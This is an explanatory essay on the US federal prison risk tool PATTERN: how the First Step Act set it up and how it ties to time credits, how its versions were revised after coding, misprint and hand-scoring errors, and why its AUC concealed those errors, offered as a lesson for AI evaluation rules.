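# What the revisions of PATTERN, the US federal prison risk tool, teach about AI evaluation rules

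## The First Step Act and the risk tool it ordered

PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs, is a points scale that estimates how likely a US federal prisoner is to reoffend after release. The Federal Bureau of Prisons (BOP) has used it since January 2020. The scale gives points for up to fifteen facts about a person, such as age, criminal history and conduct in prison, and the total places that person in one of four risk levels: minimum, low, medium or high. The level affects how soon someone can leave prison for a halfway house, home confinement or supervision in the community. BOP facilities held about 142,000 people in August 2025, according to *Federal Prisons* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. About 45 percent of people who leave federal prison are rearrested or return to federal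 prison within three years.

Congress ordered the tool in the First Step Act, which became law on 21 December 2018. The law around PATTERN is relevant to AI evaluation, even though the tool itself has little in common with a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Congress wrote a measurement into law, made people's liberty depend partly on the result, and told the government to check the measurement publicly every year. Lawmakers who want to tie legal duties to tests of AI models face a similar design problem and have much less experience to draw on. In reports published from July 2019 to August 2024, officials and their consultants described PATTERN's errors, corrections and accuracy.

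### What Congress fixed and what it left open

The rules for the tool are in 18 U.S.C. §§ 3631 to 3635. Section 3632(a) gave the Attorney General 210 days to develop and publish a "risk and needs assessment system". The system must place every prisoner in one of the four risk levels at intake and reassess that risk periodically. Reassessment must use indicators that can change during a sentence, and prisoners at every level must have a "meaningful opportunity to reduce their classification". These requirements rule out a tool that counts only a person's criminal record, even if it predicted reoffending just as well. Congress wanted one score to serve as both a forecast and an incentive, and those two purposes can conflict.

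Section 3632(d)(5) requires a new risk assessment at least once a year for prisoners who successfully take part in programmes, and more often for those at medium or high risk with less than five years to serve. BOP's own policy requires one every 180 days, or every 90 days in the last year before release. GAO found that, for people who entered prison between June 2022 and March 2024, BOP carried out 99.6 percent of first risk reassessments within a year but met its own shorter deadlines much less often.

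The U.S. Code's *Duties of the Attorney General* section, § 3631, requires the Attorney General to "review, validate, and release publicly" the system each year. The review must cover any changes to the system, a statistical validation of its tools, and an evaluation of whether the risk scores rest on indicators that can change. It must also compare reoffending rates among "similarly classified prisoners" to find "unwarranted disparities", including those between demographic groups. Under § 3631(b)(5), the Attorney General then makes any revisions he or she "determines appropriate", including updates that reduce any such disparities "to the greatest extent possible".

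Section 3632(g) requires yearly audits of how BOP uses the system. Section 3633 covers the choice of rehabilitation programmes, § 3634 covers reports to Congress, and § 3635 contains definitions. A separate provision of the Act set up an Independent Review Committee of at least six outside experts to assist the Attorney General, and required it to disband two years after the system's release.

Congress left much undecided, and most of the later trouble arose from those omissions. It did not define reoffending, so the Justice Department defined it as a new arrest or a return to federal custody within three years of release, excluding traffic offences other than drunk or drugged driving. The Department added a second measure, arrest for a suspected act of violence. Both measures therefore include arrests that never lead to a conviction and miss crimes that the police never discover. Congress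 also left the Department to choose the items on the scale, their weights and the cut points, which are the scores that separate one risk level from the next.

Congress required the Attorney General to validate the tool, but did not set a minimum accuracy, define when a disparity becomes "unwarranted", or provide for suspending the tool after a bad review. These omissions are defensible, because legislators are poorly placed to choose a statistical threshold and the open wording let the Department replace a faulty version without waiting for a new law. But they also leave the official responsible for the tool to decide whether a review's findings are serious enough to act on.

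### Earning time credits and using them

Time credits are the main reason a prisoner would care about the risk tool. Under § 3632(d)(4)(A), prisoners at any risk level earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of successful participation in approved programmes or activities. Those at minimum or low risk earn another 5 days per 30 if their risk has not increased over two consecutive assessments. Over 360 days of participation, the basic rate yields 120 days of credit and the higher rate 180. People serving sentences for offences on a list of 68 entries, including terrorism, most homicides and sexual abuse, are ineligible.

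As GAO explains, BOP gives eligible people credits for the time they spend in "earning status", not for hours in class. They keep that status unless, for example, they decline a recommended programme or go into disciplinary segregation. They can earn credits even while the prison has no programme to offer. The risk level still sets the rate at which they earn credits, and a late reassessment can delay the extra five days.

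Earning credits does not give a prisoner the right to use them. The conditions for use are in the U.S. Code's *Release of a prisoner* section, § 3624(g). The credits must first equal the time left on the sentence. The prisoner must also have lowered his or her risk during the sentence, or stayed at minimum or low risk. What follows depends on where the person is going:

- For prerelease custody, which means a halfway house or home confinement, the prisoner must have come out at minimum or low risk in the last two reassessments. The alternative is a petition to the warden, who has to find that the prisoner would not be a danger to society, has made a good-faith effort to lower the risk, and is unlikely to reoffend.
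- For supervised release, the period under a probation officer that follows many federal sentences, the prisoner must have come out at minimum or low risk in the last reassessment. BOP may start this period up to 12 months early.

The petition clause also mentions supervised release, although it sits in the paragraph on prerelease custody. Section 3632(d)(4)(E) bars prisoners with a final deportation order from applying their credits at all.

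A prisoner who spends 360 days in earning status at low risk throughout earns up to 180 days of credit and can use them once the other conditions hold. A prisoner at medium risk for the same period earns 120 days and can use none of them for prerelease custody without the warden's approval. The difference between low and medium risk is therefore up to 60 days in credit earned, but it can be as much as 180 days in credit the prisoner can use.

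Official reports often describe only the smaller effect. The Department of Justice's *First Step Act Annual Report* (2022) refers to "cut points of eligibility for inmates to earn time credits", although medium- and high-risk prisoners also earn them. BOP sorts people into a lower risk group (minimum and low) and a higher one (medium and high), and the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) cites only the five extra days to explain why that split matters. The institute (NIJ) is the Justice Department's research agency and commissions the yearly reviews. Its *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) was more careful and tied the line between low and medium risk both to credits and to decisions on early release.

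Even a prisoner who meets every condition may wait to move to prerelease custody, meaning a halfway house or home confinement. GAO found that BOP generally applied all credits towards supervised release but not towards prerelease custody. *Following the Law Is Not Decarceration* (2026), an article on BOP Reform, a site that covers the federal prisons, cites a second GAO report that counted 29,934 people who had earned enough credits to move between 31 March and 31 December 2024. BOP failed to apply all the credits for 21,190 of them, or 71 percent. Section 3624(g)(11) requires BOP to have enough places for everyone eligible. A more accurate risk score would not have helped most of these people, so a change of risk level does not necessarily change the release date, although later reviews treat the two as equivalent.

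### The versions of the tool

The 210 days ended on 19 July 2019, the date on the Attorney General's letter in the Department of Justice's *The First Step Act of 2018 Risk and Needs Assessment System* (2019). The work was hurried, because a partial government shutdown took up the first weeks and the National Institute of Justice (NIJ) hired the three developers only in April. According to NIJ's *Predicting Recidivism*, public comment came after publication, and the Department made changes in response. The revised tool, version 1.2, appeared in the Department of Justice's *The First Step Act of 2018* (2020), and BOP began scoring everyone in its custody with this version.

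In the autumn of 2020, new consultants checked the developers' data and code and found mistakes. BOP first corrected the misprinted point values on its forms, producing version 1.2-R ("revised"). The Department put off recalculating the weights until it had consulted the review committee and others. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* then presented version 1.3, which the consultants had rebuilt from corrected data. The Department adopted it, with new cut points, in April 2022 and put it into use in May.

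| Version | Date | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Original | July 2019 | First release, on the statutory deadline |
| 1.2 | January 2020 | Changes after public comment and expert advice |
| 1.2-R | 2021 | Correction of misprinted points, with the old weights kept |
| 1.3 | Proposed December 2021, adopted April 2022 | New weights from corrected data |

As of December 2026, version 1.3 still appears to be current. The Bureau of Prisons' *PATTERN Risk Assessment* page lists it as the version in use, and in January 2026 GAO described it as the most recent. In September the Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a First Step Act Office to oversee time credits and compliance with the law, but the announcement did not mention PATTERN or a successor.

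PATTERN is supposed to be reviewed every year, but the reviews have been less frequent. The Bureau of Prisons' public list, *AG Reports on FSA*, has reviews from January 2021, December 2021, March 2023 and August 2024, and had nothing later as of January 2026. GAO nevertheless treated the annual validation requirement as met. The duty to review the tool under § 3631 has no end date. The separate duty to report to Congress under § 3634 ran for five years and lapsed in 2025, and GAO has asked Congress to consider extending it.

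The reviews also unavoidably lag, because consultants have to wait three years after release to see who reoffends and then analyse the data. The August 2024 review therefore covers people released between October 2018 and September 2019, before BOP had scored anyone with PATTERN. The consultants had to calculate what those people's scores would have been.

### AUC and the two error rates

The reviews evaluate PATTERN mainly by its AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that everyone who reoffended scored higher than everyone who did not.

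Suppose ten people leave prison and four of them reoffend within three years. Those four had scores of 62, 46, 43 and 20, and the other six had scores of 48, 35, 30, 22, 14 and 3. Pairing each reoffender with each non-reoffender makes 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. The reoffender with 62 outscores all six non-reoffenders, those with 46 and 43 outscore five each, and the one with 20 outscores two, which makes 18 pairs. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the reoffender has the higher score, with ties counted as half, so here it is 18/24, or 0.75. PATTERN does about as well. In the 2024 review, NIJ reported AUCs between 0.745 and 0.776 for version 1.3, across its separate scales for men and women and for general and violent reoffending.

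Calculating the error rates also requires a cutoff between the lower and higher risk groups. Here the cutoff is 40, so anyone who scores 40 or more is in the higher group. Three of the four people in that group reoffended, and the fourth, who scored 48, did not. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders in the higher group, which is one in six, or 17 percent. The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders in the lower group. Only the person who scored 20 fits that description, so the rate is one in four, or 25 percent.

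The denominator of the false positive rate, which is easy to get wrong, is the six people who did not reoffend. A different measure, the share of the higher group who did not reoffend, is one in four. Both figures describe the same mistaken classification, and a critic and a defender of the tool can each correctly quote a different one.

If the line moves up to 50, the person with 48 drops into the lower group and the false positive rate falls to zero. But three of the four reoffenders are then in the lower group too, so the false negative rate rises to 75 percent. The AUC is still 0.75, because nobody's score has changed. Someone who read only the AUC in a yearly review could not tell that the line had moved, or that three more people now counted as low enough in risk to use their credits.

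## How PATTERN turns a prison record into a risk level

The developers had about three months to create PATTERN, so they built on what BOP already had. BOP has classified prisoners with a points form since the 1970s. The current form, BRAVO (Bureau Risk and Verification Observation), predicts serious misconduct inside prison. BOP's researchers had recently reweighted it to predict reoffending after release, and called the new version BRAVO-R. The developers kept several BRAVO-R items and added others on programmes and conduct in prison.

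PATTERN ranked people by risk only slightly better than BRAVO-R, a form BOP already owned. The Department of Justice's *First Step Act of 2018 Risk and Needs Assessment System* reported AUCs of 0.77 to 0.80 for PATTERN and 0.75 to 0.77 for BRAVO-R. The stronger argument for PATTERN was that it made more use of items that can change during a sentence, as the Act required.

### From records to points

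Version 1.3 is based on the records of 224,967 people who left federal prison between October 2008 and September 2015. The National Institute of Justice reported in its December 2021 review that the data exclude people facing deportation. They also exclude most people who entered prison before September 2006, because their BRAVO records may not be comparable with later ones. Leaving out these early entrants removes many of the people who served the longest sentences. To check the effect, the consultants scored the excluded people from a later release year, using the closest substitutes they could find. The AUCs were within 0.01 of the main results, so PATTERN seems to rank these people about as well as the others.

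The developers chose the items and their weights using the 150,592 people released in fiscal years 2009 to 2013 (the training sample), then tested the result on the 74,375 people released in the next two years (the validation sample). They needed separate people for the test because a model tends to predict slightly better for the people it was built on, as it partly fits chance patterns in their records. Testing on later releases is also more realistic than testing on a random half, since BOP would apply the tool to people who had not yet left prison.

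The developers found the weights with boosted regression, according to *Tailoring to a Mandate* (Hamilton, 2021), their journal article on the tool. A regression gives each item a weight so that the weighted sum follows the outcome as closely as possible. Ordinary regression calculates all the weights together, while boosting, in its usual form, builds them up in many small steps. It starts with the same forecast for everyone, then repeatedly finds the item that best accounts for the remaining errors and adds a little to that item's weight. An item that never reduces the errors gets no weight and drops out.

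The developers then turned the weights, or coefficients, into whole numbers that prison staff could add up by hand. They had already sorted each item into numbered categories, so the calculation is

points = 100 × coefficient × category number.

Age, for example, has six categories, numbered from 0 (over 60) to 5 (under 26). Its coefficient on the men's scale for general reoffending is 0.07, so each step adds 7 points and a man under 26 gets 35. Items that lower risk, such as completed programmes, have negative points.

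This method is easy to check, but it makes every step within an item count the same. Moving from the over-60 age category to the one below changes a man's score by as much as moving from 26–29 to under 26, whether or not the difference in reoffending is equally large.

The consultants who rebuilt the tool rounded its smallest coefficients up to 0.01 to keep those items on the scales. Some were as low as 0.001, which would have earned only a tenth of a point. Ten coefficients across the four scales were at or below 0.005, and all ten belong to items that a prisoner can change, such as education, drug treatment, work and misconduct. On the men's violence scale, the number of incident reports (findings of misconduct in prison) counts ten times as much as its original coefficient justifies. Without the rounding, the violence scales would have offered prisoners even fewer ways to lower their scores.

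### Four scales and one level

PATTERN consists of four scales, because the developers fitted separate models of general and violent reoffending for each sex. Men outnumber women almost six to one in the data. In its January 2020 update, the Department of Justice argued that a single model for both sexes would mostly reflect men and give women higher scores than their reoffending justified. Some critics thought that separate scales for men and women raised constitutional problems, but the Department kept the scales separate.

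Everyone receives a general score and a violence score, and each score has its own risk level. BOP assigns the higher of the two levels, so someone who is low on general reoffending and medium on violence is rated medium. Taking the higher level rarely changes the result. Among men released in fiscal year 2019, the National Institute of Justice found that 88.5 percent fell on the same side of the line between low and medium on both scales. Another 4.5 percent were rated medium or higher only because of the violence scale.

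### What counts as reoffending

The general scales predict whether someone will be arrested again or returned to BOP custody within three years of release, excluding arrests for most traffic offences. The violence scales predict whether someone will be arrested for a suspected act of violence in the same period. BOP's violent categories are homicide, sexual assault, robbery, assault, weapons offences and "other violent" offences. In the sample used for version 1.3, 47 percent of people met the general definition and 15 percent met the violent one.

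The Council on Criminal Justice (2024), a policy research organisation, points out that the general definition also covers technical violations, meaning breaches of the rules of supervision. According to the Department of Justice, the developers counted 17,635 of the 222,970 people in the original data as reoffending only because they violated supervised release. These people make up roughly one in six of those counted as reoffending, although some of their violations were new crimes.

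An arrest depends on what a person does, where the police are and whom they choose to stop. If two people behave identically after release, the one whose neighbourhood has far more patrols is more likely to enter the data as a reoffender. The model then adds points for whatever traits such people tend to share. Validation cannot reveal the problem, because the consultants check the scores against the same kind of arrest record. A high AUC shows that PATTERN is good at predicting arrest, but not how well it predicts crime, because the AUC doesn't measure how closely arrests follow crime.

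Commenters in 2019 asked the Department to count only convictions. It had a good practical reason to refuse, because BOP estimated that about half of the reconviction data was missing. States report court outcomes differently, and some send only arrests, so a person's recorded outcome would have depended heavily on the state. Convictions can also come too late to be counted. In the Department's example, someone arrested for murder two and a half years after release and convicted eight months later would count as a success under a three-year conviction measure. The Department considered a five-year period to address this, but did not have the data.

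The Department promised to keep looking for better records. In September 2023, BOP's research office began working with data science professors and students at the University of California, Berkeley, to develop a reconviction measure, according to the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *FBOP Partners with UC Berkeley* (2023). BOP hoped to become the first part of the Justice Department to look beyond rearrest when it studies reoffending. In August 2024, the National Institute of Justice still had no date for the results and said nobody would know for some time whether PATTERN could be trained and validated on reconvictions.

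### A worked score

A hypothetical 28-year-old man has a high school degree and 4 to 6 criminal history points, which the federal sentencing guidelines assign for earlier sentences. His current offence was not violent, and he has no history of violence, escape or sex offences. BOP's records show a drug problem for which he has completed no treatment. He has had one minor incident report, more than a year ago, and he pays what he owes to victims and dependants. He has completed three programmes and one work programme. The table shows his points under version 1.3 for men, with the possible range for each item in brackets.

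| Item | His record | General | Violent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 28 | 28 (0 to 35) | 16 (0 to 20) |
| Sex offence conviction | No | 0 (0 to 2) | Not used |
| Current offence violent | No | 0 (0 to 5) | 0 (0 to 7) |
| Criminal history points | 4 to 6 | 16 (0 to 40) | 6 (0 to 15) |
| History of escapes | None | 0 (0 to 9) | 0 (0 to 6) |
| History of violence | None | 0 (0 to 7) | 0 (0 to 14) |
| Education | High school degree | −2 (−2 to 0) | −2 (−2 to 0) |
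| Drug programme status | Need, no treatment | 0 (−6 to 0) | 0 (−3 to 0) |
| All incident reports | One | 1 (0 to 3) | 1 (0 to 3) |
| Serious incident reports | None | 0 (0 to 3) | 0 (0 to 3) |
| Time since last incident | Over 12 months | 0 (0 to 3) | 0 (0 to 3) |
| Time since last serious incident | None | Women only | Women only |
| Refusal to pay obligations | No | 0 (0 to 2) | Not used |
| Programmes completed | Three | −6 (−12 to 0) | −2 (−4 to 0) |
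| Work programmes completed | One | −1 (−2 to 0) | −1 (−2 to 0) |
| **Total** | | **36** (−22 to 109) | **18** (−11 to 71) |

Both of his scores are low under the cut points in effect since 2022, so his risk level is low. Under the cut points first proposed for version 1.3, a score of 36 would have been medium.

Age and criminal history account for 44 of the 45 points that count against him on the general scale. His three programmes take off 6 points, and turning 30 will take off 7. If he had completed eleven programmes, a second work programme and residential drug treatment, and had no incident report, he would have scored 24.

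On the table's drug item, a man with no recorded drug problem gets 6 points off. A man who has a problem and completes the full residential treatment gets only 4 off, so he still scores worse. That gap is reasonable in a forecast, but discouraging when the score is also meant to encourage treatment.

The record used for this item is also imprecise. The Department of Justice admitted in 2020 that BRAVO's drug item counts anyone with a drug- or alcohol-related conviction, including dealers who have never used drugs. The Department planned to switch to a better measure once one was available in a central database, but version 1.3 still relies on BRAVO. If the man in the example only sold drugs, he arguably should not have received these 6 points.

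### Scores that had to be able to fall

The First Step Act requires that prisoners at every risk level have a real chance to lower their classification. In July 2019 the Department of Justice said that 99 percent of prisoners could become eligible for early release. That estimate came from the points table and the cut points, so it showed what was arithmetically possible, not how many people's scores had fallen far enough to qualify.

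Many people doubted that the tool gave prisoners much chance to lower their risk level. The Department received nearly 175 comments and statements during a 45-day comment period and held two days of listening sessions in September. The National Institute of Justice's *Stakeholder Statements Submitted to NIJ’s September Listening Sessions* (2019) contains statements from the sessions. Commenters wanted more items that prisoners could change and fewer that might carry racial bias into the score. Some cited an online model of PATTERN in which prisoners seemed unable to move to a lower level, though the Independent Review Committee found errors in that model. Others asked for the underlying data to test the tool themselves. The Department refused because its agreements with the states that supplied the arrest records prohibit sharing them.

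The Department released its revisions on 15 January 2020, the date of the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *FSA Update* (2020). Version 1.2 dropped two items that critics had linked to racial bias: age at first arrest or conviction, and voluntary surrender. The second item rewarded people who reported to prison without an escort. Courts mostly allow this for defendants who were free before trial. The Department estimated that dropping both items reduced accuracy by about one percent, and the review committee agreed that this was acceptable.

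The Department also added two items, one for the time since a prisoner's last incident and one for the time since the last serious incident. It began counting more kinds of programme, including psychological treatment and a faith-based programme, and merged vocational courses and jobs in the federal prison industries into one work item.

The next table compares the most points each item could add or remove on the men's general scale. Points in different versions are not strictly comparable because the cut points also changed.

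| Item | July 2019 | Version 1.2 | Version 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at first conviction | +12 | Dropped | Dropped |
| Voluntary surrender | −12 | Dropped | Dropped |
| Current age | +30 | +35 | +35 |
| Criminal history | +30 | +40 | +40 |
| Misconduct in prison, all items | +15 | +18 | +9 |
| Programmes completed | −12 | −8 | −12 |

Much of the dropped items' weight shifted to the items that remained. Age at first conviction and voluntary surrender together could separate two men by 24 points. After they were removed, the maximum for current age rose by 5 points and the maximum for criminal history by 10. Regressions usually shift weight this way when items overlap. Someone with an early first conviction tends to have a long record too, so the criminal history item picks up part of the lost information. Removing a suspect item therefore reduces its influence by less than the points table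 suggests.

The credit for programmes went down, although commenters had asked for it to go up. In the text of its January 2020 update, the Department of Justice still said that a man who completed more than ten programmes would get 12 points off his score, but the tables in the same document listed 8. Version 1.3 restored the 12 points but halved the total for misconduct.

One of the new items, the time since the last serious incident, had no statistical support on the men's general scale. The National Institute of Justice later reported that the fitted model had dropped it, but version 1.2 included it anyway. Version 1.3 uses it only for women. A weak item may be worth keeping because it gives prisoners a reason to behave well, and the Act arguably encourages this. But the Department had described the weights as the product of scientific research, and readers of the points table could not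 tell which items had been included for other reasons.

The Department rejected a proposal to stop counting supervised release violations as reoffending. Critics believed that courts revoke supervision more often for Black and Hispanic people. The Department found that about 7.9 percent of white, 7.3 percent of Black and 7.5 percent of Hispanic people had reoffended only by violating supervised release, and concluded that counting violations did not increase racial disparity. The figures support that conclusion for those three groups, but the same table shows 13.8 percent for "other" people, meaning Asian and Native American prisoners, which the Department did not discuss.

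The score and the credit system also still counted different programmes. As the National Institute of Justice defined the item for version 1.3, eleven kinds of programme count towards the score. In 2023, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics, the Justice Department's statistical agency, BOP had 49 approved programmes to reduce reoffending and 60 approved "productive activities". Many of these were missing from the older data, so the developers could not estimate their effect. Adult continuing education lowers the score, but BOP does not list it among the approved programmes. A prisoner who follows BOP's list may therefore earn credits without getting closer to the risk level needed to use them.

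### How far scores fall in practice

Scores tend to fall during a sentence. In its August 2024 review, the National Institute of Justice compared the first and last assessments of 29,954 men released in fiscal year 2019. Their general scores fell by an average of 7.5 points. By the last assessment, 30.5 percent had moved to a lower general risk level, 66.5 percent had stayed the same and 3 percent had moved up. The results for women were similar, with 29.2 percent moving down.

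For time credits, the combined level matters more than the general one. The share of men at minimum or low risk on both scales rose from 40.4 percent at the first assessment to 49.9 percent at the last. This shows a real opportunity for some prisoners, but it is far below the 99 percent figure from July 2019.

Part of the fall in scores comes from ageing. On the general scale, the average man lost 2.4 points because he moved into an older age category, which is 32 percent of the total fall. On the violence scale, age accounted for 47 percent of the fall among men. It accounted for much less among women, 17 percent on the general scale and 7 percent on the violence scale. Age usually puts older prisoners at the lower risk levels. The Bureau of Justice Statistics found that 94 percent of federal prisoners aged 65 or over were at minimum or low risk at the end of 2023.

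The 32 percent understates how much of the fall comes from the passage of time. The Department counts history of violence and history of escapes among its eleven "dynamic" items, and age among the four "static" ones. But the points for past violence and escapes also shrink as the years go by. A serious violent act adds 7 points to a man's general score in the first five years, 6 until the tenth year, 4 until the fifteenth and 2 after that. His points fall even if he completes no programmes, as long as he avoids new violence. NIJ did not report how much of the remaining 68 percent came from programmes. Programmes cannot have contributed much for the 45 percent of men in the full release group who had completed none that count, and only 7 percent had completed the eleven or more needed for the full 12-point reduction.

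Changes in risk level and score are related to reoffending. Of the men who moved to a lower general level, 35.5 percent reoffended within three years, compared with 47.4 percent of those who stayed at the same level and 64.8 percent of those who moved up. Some of this gap could reflect differences in their first scores, so the consultants also compared people with the same first score. Among men with the same first score, each point gained between the first and last assessment was associated with about 6 percent higher odds of general reoffending.

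NIJ concluded that people who lower their scores are at reduced risk. This is true as a forecast, but it does not show that the programmes reduced the risk. People who finish eleven courses and stay out of trouble probably differed from people who don't before they signed up, and comparing scores cannot separate that difference from the effect of the courses.

These men also had no PATTERN score to improve, because BOP began using the tool only after they had left. They took courses for other reasons, and the points for programmes reflect how people like them behaved after release. Since 2020, prisoners have had a direct reason to complete courses, because doing so lowers their scores. If many people now enrol for that reason, a completed course may be a weaker indicator of their risk than it was in the data used to build the tool.

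## The coding and scoring errors found after the tool was in use

The programme points in version 1.2 also had a more basic flaw. The developers meant to count the courses people completed, but their code counted the courses people joined. In August 2020, NIJ hired outside consultants for the first yearly review, and they went through the developers' data, code and notes. Nobody reported the mistake until that autumn, when BOP had been scoring everyone in its custody for more than half a year.

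The consultants found errors in the data used to set the weights, and misprints in the points that the Department had published. BOP's researchers separately found that software often gave people a different risk level than staff had calculated by hand. These problems had different causes and needed different fixes, though critics and reporters have sometimes treated them as the same problem.

### Errors in the developers' data

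Several items in the developers' data did not match their published definitions. In its January 2021 review, the National Institute of Justice explained that the code counted each day of work in the federal prison industries as a separate work programme. The work item has only three categories (none, one, and two or more), so a man who worked there for two days was placed in the top category. People who completed both residential and non-residential drug treatment got credit only for the non-residential kind, which lowers the score by fewer points. The programme count also left out drug education, which the Department had said it included.

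The most widespread error was measuring items at the wrong time. BOP scores people in prison using what it knows on the day of the assessment, but the developers measured twelve of the fifteen items on the day of release. They also took education from the first assessment, when they should have used the latest. The error didn't affect the two items about the type of offence, which don't change during a sentence.

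Up to a year could pass between the last assessment and release, and prisons tend to provide drug treatment shortly before release. In the developers' data, 21 percent of people had completed some form of treatment. The National Institute of Justice reported in December 2021 that the figure was 7 percent when the consultants used updated records and counted only treatment completed by the last assessment. The developers had in effect given their model information that BOP would not have when it scored someone.

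They also left in people who had died within three years of release, although they reported removing them. A person who dies soon after leaving prison can look like a success in these data. The January review put the number of these deaths at 1,618, but the December review removed only 42 people for this reason.

BOP's staff followed the published definitions for most of these items, so they counted completed courses and used a person's age on the day of assessment. BOP therefore applied the weights to different facts from those used to set them. For misconduct, BOP counted incident reports from the last ten years, including any from detention before trial, whereas the developers' data for version 1.2 had no time limit and left out the period before trial.

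One badly measured item can distort the weights of correctly measured items, so the consultants had to rerun the whole procedure. With corrected data, 37 of the 60 weights (fifteen items on each of four scales) changed.

A hypothetical 28-year-old man has 4 to 6 criminal history points, a high school degree, no drug problem and no incidents, and has completed one work programme and no courses. Under the corrected score sheet for version 1.2, he scores 30 on the general scale, the highest score that counts as low risk. Under version 1.3 he scores 35, because his degree and lack of a drug problem take off fewer points. The cut points that the consultants first proposed for version 1.3 would put him at medium risk.

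### Misprinted points

The consultants also compared the points in the Department's reports with those the developers had used in their analysis, and found four mistakes.

| Scale and item | Published | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Men, violent: time since last serious incident | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Women, general: time since last serious incident | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| Women, violent: criminal history | 0, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
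| Men, general: highest score for minimum risk | 10 | 8 |

BOP had copied the wrong numbers onto its score sheets. The criminal history misprint was the most serious. Medium risk began at 20 points on the women's violence scale, so a woman in the highest criminal history category reached it on that item alone. Other misprints favoured prisoners. Men who scored 9 or 10 on the general scale counted as minimum risk when they should have counted as low risk.

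These mistakes were easy to fix because the right numbers already existed. BOP corrected its forms and committed to reassessing, by the end of February 2021, the 1,745 people whose risk level the misprints had changed. The corrected version, 1.2-R, still had the faulty weights.

### Scores added up by hand

Until 2021, staff filled in a paper form for each prisoner and added up the points. BOP's research office had written a program that calculated scores from its databases, and used it to check the staff's work for everyone in custody on 28 November 2020. The program produced a different risk level from the one on record for more than 20 percent of them, or at least 26,000 people. The consultants repeated the check and got the same result.

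It was hard to find out why, because staff had entered only the final risk level into the computer, without the total score or the points for each item. The research office had to collect a sample of paper forms from BOP's regional offices. Disagreements were most common on complicated items such as incident reports and programmes, but staff and software sometimes differed even on whether someone had a sex offence conviction.

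The 20 percent figure measures disagreement, so some of the mistakes may have been in the program or its data. BOP later changed some of the program's data sources and adjusted its code. Even so, a prisoner's level evidently depended quite heavily on who or what calculated the score. This was probably the largest of the three problems, but the January 2021 review did not mention it, and NIJ reported it in December.

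BOP responded by replacing hand scoring with software. NIJ dates full automation to August 2021, while the Department of Justice dates it to June 2021 in its April 2022 report. Software applies the same rules to everyone and can draw on more recent records. For example, the old source of education data could be a year out of date, while the new one is updated daily. But automation cannot correct a bad weight, and a software error would affect every prisoner it applied to.

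### How many people changed level

To estimate the effect of the errors, the consultants and BOP's researchers separately scored the November 2020 population under version 1.2, including its misprints, and under a provisional version 1.3. They used software to score both versions, so the comparison excludes mistakes by staff.

| Result under provisional version 1.3 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 122,891 | 7,778 |
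| Any change of level | 13,410 (10.9%) | 760 (9.8%) |
| From low up to medium or high | 2,337 | 248 |
| From medium down to low | 2,793 | 100 |
| Crossed between the lower and higher groups | 5,130 (4.2%) | 348 (4.5%) |

In total, 14,170 people changed risk level. This is probably the source of the "about 14,000" people in the wrong categories in WUNC's *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners win early*, a National Public Radio story from January 2022. The number is right, but fewer people stood to lose time credits. About 6,000 moved between medium and high, and another 2,700 between minimum and low. The remaining 5,478 crossed the line between low and medium, which matters for credits. Version 1.2 had placed 2,893 of them too high and 2,585 too low.

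The totals at each level hardly changed, because the consultants chose the new cut points to keep them about the same. A report that gave only the share of prisoners at each level would not have shown most of this movement.

The women's violence scale changed most. Version 1.2 rated 390 women high on it, and only 41 of them were still high under the provisional version. The doubled criminal history points probably explain much of this drop. Most of these women had a general score that kept them at medium or high, so only 100 women moved down into the lower group overall.

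NIJ argued that the errors had not affected anyone's ability to earn credits, because the pandemic had shut down most programmes. But BOP was also using PATTERN to help decide whom to send to home confinement during the pandemic. Upturn (2020), a group that works on technology and justice, objected in an April 2020 letter that only people at minimum risk would get priority, so the line between minimum and low also mattered for that decision. On the November figures, version 1.2 rated 767 people low whom the provisional version had rated minimum, and did the reverse for 1,912 people. Nobody has reported how many of them missed a transfer as a result, and the risk level was only one of several factors.

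The argument about credits also weakened over time. Under its final rule of January 2022, BOP awarded credits dating back to December 2018, so the pandemic period could count after all.

### Why the AUC hardly changed

These errors did not show up in the AUC. The next table gives the published figures for each scale. The version 1.3 figures come from people released in fiscal years 2014 and 2015, scored at their last assessment.

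| Scale | July 2019 | Version 1.2 | Version 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, general | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Men, violent | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Women, general | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Women, violent | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

The corrected version had a slightly lower AUC than the faulty ones, so someone choosing by AUC would have kept a version with errors. The comparison is not strict, because the consultants rebuilt the data and used only what was on record at the last assessment. The developers had also used later information, which probably made prediction a little easier.

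The AUC depends only on the order in which the scores rank people, so an error can push someone over a cut point without changing it. In the earlier example of ten people, one man who did not reoffend had a score of 35, and the higher risk group began at 40. If a coding error added 6 points to his score, he would move into the higher risk group with a 41, and the false positive rate would double from one in six to two in six. But he would still rank below the reoffenders with 43, 46 and 62 and above the one with 20, so the AUC would still be 0.75.

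Bigger errors change the order of people's scores, mostly where the scores were already close. The 63,848 men in the validation sample form about a billion pairs of one reoffender and one non-reoffender. If a faulty weight shifts some men by a few points, most of those pairs keep their order, and the reversals partly cancel out.

Errors can also cancel out within one person's score. The man in the previous section's worked example has 36 points on the general scale under both version 1.2-R and version 1.3. Under the new weights, his degree takes off two fewer points and his three programmes take off two more. Related items can also substitute for one another. People who join many courses tend to complete many, so the wrong count was probably still a useful predictor.

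Rank order is only part of the reason the AUC did not reveal these errors. The developers had tested the tool on people released later, but they prepared those people's records with the same code, so the test data contained the same mistakes as the training data. The misprints and the hand scoring could not have affected the AUC, because the developers calculated it by computer with the correct points. Their figures were for a tool that BOP was not using. A summary score can hide this sort of problem in other fields too, including tests of AI models.

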